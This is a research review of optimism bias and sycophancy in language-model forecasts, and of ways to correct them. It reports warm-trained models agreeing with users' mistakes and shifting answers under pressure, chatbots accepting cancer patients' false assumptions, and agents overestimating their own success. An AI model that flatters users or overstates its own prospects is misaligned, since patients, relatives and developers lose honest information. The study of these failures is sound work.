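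The nine pairs are also closer to two independent observations than to nine, because models in the same family share much of their training. Even if the pairs were independent and each was equally likely to move up or down, all five Qwen pairs would move the same way by chance one time in 16, and all four Llama pairs one time in 8.

The data don't fully support two of the paper's summary claims. It describes Qwen's post-training as compressing the bias in all five pairs, but Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B ended up further from zero than they began. It also says post-training sets the sign of the bias, but the sign changed in only six of the eleven pairs, and in one of those it moved to −0.1, practically zero.

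Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the families differ because Alibaba's rewards emphasize truthfulness and Meta's emphasize helpfulness, while Google trained Gemma 2 to imitate a larger conversational model. Testing these explanations would require training one base model with several rewards, since the companies' methods differ in many other ways.

### Models retrained to be warm

Some developers also train models to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations that users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning. They then used instruction tuning, not RLHF, to retrain five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, one of Qwen and one of Mistral.

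Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. Before warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was largest on the medical questions, at 8.6 points.

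The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness had no clear effect. Warm models also agreed more often with users' mistakes, with an error rate 11 points higher than the originals' when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals', but the average effect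 of warmth training fell only slightly, to 7.0 points, after adjusting for length.

### A dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training conversations, rather than the warmth, did the damage. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and retrained three models on either ChatGPT's original replies or warm versions of them. If warmth were the problem, training on the original replies should have done little harm.

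Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also used three of the tests, which cover trivia, common misconceptions and medical exams. Averaged over these tests and the three models, accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points with either kind of reply. Llama and Qwen did slightly worse with the warm replies than with the originals, but DeepSeek did better. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on long conversations prepares models poorly for short factual questions.

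The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their three models were small, with 8 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style control only on larger models. They didn't run it on their smallest, Llama 8B, which was the only model that did worse on a test of general knowledge, dropping 8.6 points. Almost any retraining may degrade small models, while larger ones may degrade mainly when trained for warmth. The cold control is also imperfect, because cold replies were concise as well as unemotional, and concision may help on factual questions.

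In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the three models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test tasks. When the training answers were warm, scores on mathematics and common misconceptions fell by at most 4 points. But all three models lost 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally. When the training answers used a tone suited to each subject, one model gained 20 points on the same test and the other two lost 6 to 8. A model would make a similar error if it told a researcher that the chance of recovery was 2% but gave a frightened relative a higher figure.

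Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, has uneven effects. In the same paper, an instruction to be warm lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. It raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score. The mathematics gain may have occurred because the long instruction also helped the model organize its reasoning.

Both papers tested facts, not forecasts. A warm model that agrees the Earth is flat makes an error, but not an optimistic one, and a higher error rate on medical exams could come from overestimating danger as easily as from underestimating it. The result for sadness is the most relevant to the daughter, because her message would probably express sadness. But a sad user may expect the worst, and a model that agrees with her would then be too pessimistic.

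Researchers could test whether warmth training causes optimism using the models Ibrahim and colleagues already trained. They would give the original, warm and cold versions the records of patients whose outcomes are known, including many who recovered, and ask for each patient's chance of survival. In half the requests, the user would also express sadness. If warmth causes optimism, the warm models' signed error (predicted minus actual survival) should be higher than the cold models', and the difference should grow when the user expresses sadness.

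### Reassurance in conversation

A chatbot can also give false hope without stating any probability, for example by accepting a mistaken assumption. If a patient with incurable cancer asks how soon he can return to work once chemotherapy has cured him, a reply about fatigue and part-time hours implies that he will be cured.

In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), physicians rated answers to real questions from cancer patients and generally scored language models higher than human social workers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.13, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.91 and Llama 3.1 405B 3.57, compared with 3.20 for the social workers. But the physicians noticed that when a question contained a false assumption, the models often answered without correcting it. Such an answer can leave a patient expecting a cure even if it is kind, detailed and accurate in every sentence.

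A model can accept a patient's false assumption without having a preference for good news. If the patient wrongly believes that a treatable cancer leaves no options, a model that accepts this will discourage them. The direction of the error depends on what patients believe. Most of the patients surveyed by Weeks and colleagues didn't rule out a cure for their incurable cancers, so an uncritical chatbot would probably confirm false hope more often than false despair among patients like them.

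Reassurance can also come from the choice of topics. McDarby, Mroz and colleagues, in *Hospice care could be a compassionate choice*, collected 96 ChatGPT replies to an invented patient with advanced melanoma who wanted help deciding about care. They varied details such as the patient's age and insurance, whether someone had recommended hospice, and what the patient's adult daughter thought of that recommendation. Replies to messages that mentioned a hospice recommendation discussed hospice more often, but they also suggested a second opinion more often.

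Getting a second opinion is sensible before such a decision, but suggesting one also implies that the first doctor may be wrong, which can sustain hope without any claim about the odds. The replies mentioned clinical trials more often for 45-year-old patients than for patients of 65 or 85. That could reflect greater hope for younger patients, or real differences in who joins trials and who wants more treatment. The replies described hospice mainly as a source of comfort and support. About a third of the replies that could have mentioned the daughter's opinion did, and they stressed the importance of talking to her about the patient's values.

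These replies covered hospice openly, so they don't look like denial. But McDarby and colleagues recorded which topics came up, not whether ChatGPT's replies included an estimate of how long the patient was likely to live. A reply could cover second opinions, trials and comfort but leave out the prognosis. The replies also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

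*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize models for users' well-being, separates reassurance from endorsement. A chatbot can comfort the daughter without endorsing her hope of a cure, for example by telling her that her fear makes sense and that she won't have to face the coming weeks alone. The paper argues that preference labels which reward affirmation teach models to confuse reassurance with endorsement.

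Models may be less likely to withdraw an early reassurance in longer conversations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident in the answers presented as their own. Sycophancy would have made them more confident in the user's answers. If the same happens with forecasts, a chatbot that has told the daughter her mother has a good chance may sound even surer when she asks whether it is certain.

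Researchers could test whether reassurance changes a model's forecast or only its wording by asking the model for a patient's chance of recovery, then having it reply to a message from the patient's relative. Other people would read only the reply and estimate the chance of recovery it implies. If the model states 2% and readers infer 20%, a test that records only stated probabilities would not detect the difference.

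## Methods for correcting optimistic forecasts

### Warning the model about its bias

The easiest correction is a warning in the prompt. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell by about 3.6 points, from 49.5% to 46.0%. Comparing this fall with the model's Skew of +10, they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

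That comparison is unsound because the change in Skew depends on which estimates fell, and the paper doesn't report Skew after the warning. If the estimates of success and failure both fell by 3.6 points, Skew dropped by 7.2, or nearly three quarters. If the average covers only the questions about success, and the model also raised its estimates of failure by 3.6 points, as a less hopeful forecaster would, Skew didn't change. The scenarios also have no real outcomes, so nobody can tell whether 46.0% is more accurate than 49.5%.

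Researchers can use real data to test whether warning a model about other biases reduces them. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the past 12 monthly returns of unnamed American stocks and asked for the next one. Other things being equal, if the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast was 3.9 points higher. In reality, the next return tended to be about 0.5 points lower. Defining extrapolation bias in the prompt and telling the model to avoid it reduced the 3.9-point effect to 2.3 points. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" raised the effect to 4.3 points.

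Warning models about overconfidence had no measurable effect on their Brier scores in the broadest test of forecasting prompts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain question, using four models from 2024 and 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning moved their forecasts further from 50% and made the score worse by 0.03, a large loss when the models averaged 0.21 to 0.23 and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

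A warning about optimism bias indicates which way a model should adjust its forecasts, but not by how much. It also assumes that the model has the bias.

### Asking an agent to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues had the reviewing agent search a finished software repair for bugs before estimating whether it would work, instead of giving the agent a warning. In one case, the repair was a plausible one-line addition that ultimately failed. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that other code would still leave the new field out of the output.

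Bug hunting gave the best calibration of the methods used before or after the work, but its estimates still exceeded the actual success rate by 20 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 26 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Bug hunting also cost more than twice as much per task as ordinary review.

GPT's search seems to have added no information. Its estimates fell by 12 points for repairs that failed and 11 for repairs that worked, so subtracting a constant would have done as well. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. This suggests those two models found real problems, although neither difference is statistically significant.

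Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower calibration error for GPT by adjusting its ordinary estimates afterwards. They used Platt scaling, which chooses two numbers, *a* and *b*, to fit a record of outcomes:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

If a model doubles the odds of every good outcome, setting *a* = 1 and *b* = −ln 2 corrects its estimates exactly. For GPT, the adjustment reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. But GPT's original estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones, so the corrected estimates must nearly all be close to its overall success rate of 35%. They would be useful for planning a budget but not for choosing which repairs to accept.

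### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes make better guesses if they guess more than once and take the average. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a similar method on language models. Each model gave five probabilities in one reply, with a weight for each, and Jhang calculated the weighted average. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher both drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for a single estimate, it answered 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

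Asking for several estimates and averaging them reduced error in some models and increased it in others. In one test, the prompt revealed that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so any answer below 100% was an error. Asking for five estimates increased the error by 10.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a later experiment, the harm came from asking a more complicated question. Requesting weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points, while using those weights in the average changed them by less than 0.1.

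The order in which a model gives its estimates may also matter. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave one estimate and 19.3 when it gave five. The error fell to 7.3 when the model committed to a single estimate before listing the five in ascending order.

Jhang didn't test optimism, and there is little reason to expect this method to reduce it. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but an optimistic model's five estimates will probably all be too high. When a good outcome is very unlikely, averaging can even add optimism. If a model lists 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% with equal weights, the middle estimate is 2% but the average is 4.6%, because estimates can be much further above 2% than below it.

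### Asking about success and failure

Two-sided averaging, used for the earlier table of averaged chances of success, can also correct forecasts. It averages the stated percent chance of success with 100 minus the stated percent chance of failure. The user has to ask for the two chances in separate conversations.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of surviving the year.

| Model | P(survives) | P(fails) | Corrected forecast |
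|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points to every answer | 30% | 90% | 20% |
| Consistently optimistic | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Optimistic, and adds 10 points to every answer | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Moves every forecast a fifth of the way toward 50% | 26% | 74% | 26% |

The method completely removes the tendency to assign high probabilities to whichever outcome the question mentions. It does not correct optimism or hedging, because those errors raise the estimated probability of survival and lower that of failure by the same amount.

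The correction also works less well when the true chance is near zero. If an event has a 2% chance, a model that adds 10 points to each answer would give 12% for the event and 108% for its opposite, but the second answer can't exceed 100%. An answer of 100% for the opposite implies 0% for the event, and the average of 12% and 0% is 6%, three times the true chance.

### Starting from the record of similar cases

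Reference-class forecasting starts with how similar cases turned out, then adjusts for what is different about the current one. It follows from Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of the planning fallacy, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has promoted it for large projects.

The British government has made this a standard procedure. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists percentages to add to a project's estimated cost and duration, based on a 2002 study of past overruns by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. Planners should start with the higher figure for their type of project, which for costs is 24% for a standard building, 51% for an unusual one such as a specialist hospital, and 200% for equipment and software development.

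In the Treasury's example, planners add 51% to a hospital's estimated cost of £100 million, which raises the forecast to £151 million. They can then reduce the addition if they have dealt with known causes of overruns, for instance by considering only contractors who have already delivered such a building. These steps remove about 24% of the addition, which lowers it to 39% and the forecast to £139 million. The guidance requires independent checks of the evidence before any reduction, which makes it harder for optimistic planners to argue the forecast back down.

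The starting figures are average past overruns at the outline stage, so many projects would exceed them, although the Treasury calls them upper bounds. The guidance has no percentages for benefits that fall short, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data. A new railway would therefore get a standard correction for its cost but not for its passenger numbers. The approach remains in use, and HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a chapter on adjusting for optimism bias.

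Developers of forecasting systems give models similar advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for testing and training forecasting agents, instructs its agents to find the typical outcome for similar cases before considering the details, so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the forecast.

Asking models for the historical frequency of similar events before they forecast has a small measured benefit. When Schoenegger and colleagues tested this, the Brier score improved by 0.011, and a related prompt about frequencies improved it by 0.014. These gains were among the largest in the study, but it compared 37 prompts, so either could be due to chance. The first prompt also lowered the average probability the models gave to "yes" from 45.3% to 42.8%. That might offset a lean toward "yes", but "yes" wasn't always good news, so the drop doesn't show that the models became less optimistic.

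The models had to recall those frequencies from memory. Giving them the right figure should help more. It did in OptimismBench's control questions, where models repeated the stated odds. A harder test would supply a base rate and several hopeful details, then measure how far the details moved the forecast away from real outcomes.

The wrong comparison group can also reintroduce optimism. If 15% of all patients with a type of cancer recover but only 2% of those with advanced disease do, a model that starts from 15% for a patient with advanced disease has followed the instructions, but its forecast is still far too optimistic. When an agent forecasts its own work, the closest comparison is its success rate on similar tasks, which someone has to record and put in the prompt.

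### Fine-tuning on stock returns

Training can change a forecast more than a warning can, because it adjusts the model itself. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on stock returns from 2001 to 2011. Each question gave a stock's returns over the past 12 months, and the answer was its actual next return. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which cost a few hundred dollars, and left the original network unchanged. They then tested the model on 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024.

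| | Change in forecast when the latest return is 10 points higher |
|---|---|
| Original model | +3.9 points |
| With a warning about extrapolation | +2.3 points |
| After fine-tuning | −1.2 points |
| Actual returns | −0.5 points |

Fine-tuning eliminated the extrapolation but overcorrected, so the model expected reversals more than twice as large as the real ones. It did get better at predicting which stocks would do well. Before fine-tuning, stocks with higher forecasts had slightly lower returns, and afterwards they had higher returns.

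But the training also made the model too optimistic. Before fine-tuning, its average forecast was 1.1% a month, the same as the average return. Afterward it was 2.9%, which compounds to 41% a year instead of 14%. Gao and colleagues report these averages but don't discuss the change. Their main test can't detect it, because the test compares stocks with one another after removing the average for each month and each company.

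The choice of temperature may explain the rise. Stocks go up in most months, so a model that learns from individual returns and always picks the likeliest answer will nearly always forecast a gain, leaving out the losses that lower the true average. Whatever the cause, the same training can remove one forecasting error and add another, so researchers should check signed error even when they are trying to correct something else.

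### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state probabilities, provided that the reward favors honest ones. The corrections to reward models described earlier relied on people's preferences, but a reward can use the outcome itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used a reward based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

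Here *c* is the agent's stated chance of success, and *Y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is *p*, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when *c* equals *p*. For a task that an agent completes 30% of the time, the average rewards are:

| Stated chance | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.79 |
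| 50% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.63 |

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the reward were one minus that penalty, an agent with a 30% chance of success would average 0.58 for forecasting 30% and 0.70 for forecasting 0%. Training would teach it to forecast 0% for every task with less than an even chance of success.

Hathidara trained a small Qwen model to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and to state its chance of success at every step. Before training, its stated chance averaged 47.5% across all steps, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed ones ran longer.) Training with four versions of a reward for accurate forecasts lowered the average to between 8% and 16%, and calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. After training without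 such a reward, calibration error was 0.43.

Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, but the trained agents also learned somewhat more. Among the 10% of early steps where they were most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. They got better at recognizing which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

### Why rare successes are hard to learn

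Honest forecasts earn the best average Brier reward at every probability, but the reward gives little incentive to be precise near zero. If the true chance is 1%, saying 5% adds (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016, to the average loss. Saying 70% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.04, which is 25 times as much. Training to improve the average reward will therefore mostly improve mid-range forecasts, even though a fivefold exaggeration of a small risk may matter more to a patient.

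Chance makes the problem worse. When an attempt fails, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0024 higher than a forecast of 5%, but when it succeeds, the 5% forecast scores 0.0776 higher. One lucky success therefore offsets 32 failures. Hathidara's agent learned from 24 attempts at a time, so a single success in a batch of nearly hopeless tasks would have rewarded the inflated 5% forecast over the 1% forecast.

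A logarithmic reward, based on the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, also encourages honest forecasts and puts more weight on small probabilities. Its penalty for the 70% error is only 3.5 times its penalty for the 5% error. But an agent that says 0% and then succeeds receives an infinite penalty, so developers have to set a limit. In a separate experiment with an online shopping game, Hathidara found no clear difference between the two rewards in how well the agent ranked its chances, but that comparison doesn't show which reward produces more accurate forecasts near zero.

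Two of the four ALFWorld rewards also gave the agent a small bonus for staying away from 0% and 100%. The bonus was 0.4 × c × (1 − c), which moves the most profitable answer from *p* to

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

With that reward added to the ordinary Brier reward, an agent with a 2% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by reporting 16%, and one with a 98% chance by reporting 84%. This is the hedging rule from the discussion of the floor problem, but it shifts forecasts further toward 50%. The two versions with the added reward had calibration errors of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the two without it. A developer who adds this reward to keep training stable could therefore make an agent appear optimistic about cases with little chance of success.

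### When a correction goes too far

Corrections that lower every estimate look best when most test cases end badly. The hedger described earlier gives an 11.6% chance of recovery to patients whose true chance is 2%. A developer who tested only those patients might subtract 9.6 points from every forecast, which would eliminate the error. But the hedger also gives 88.4% to patients who have a 98% chance of recovery after routine surgery. The same subtraction would lower that forecast to 78.8%, implying a 21% risk of death when the true risk is 2%.

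A correction that improves one model's forecasts can make another's worse. Halving the odds of success corrects a model that doubles them, but it turns an accurate model's 50% forecast into 33% and its 80% forecast into 67%. A bank that halved accurate odds could reject sound businesses and never discover the mistake, because it wouldn't see how those businesses would have done with a loan.

Training on outcomes can also make a model too pessimistic when it is used on different cases. Hathidara's agents learned to expect failure in a game they usually lost, so they might be too pessimistic about easier tasks. Training on medical records could also teach a model the doctors' pessimism, since some patients die after doctors decide to withdraw treatment.

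Forecasters need to know the direction of a model's error before they correct it. GPT-4 greatly underestimated survival among the Haifa stroke patients, so a warning about optimism that lowered its estimates would have made them less accurate.
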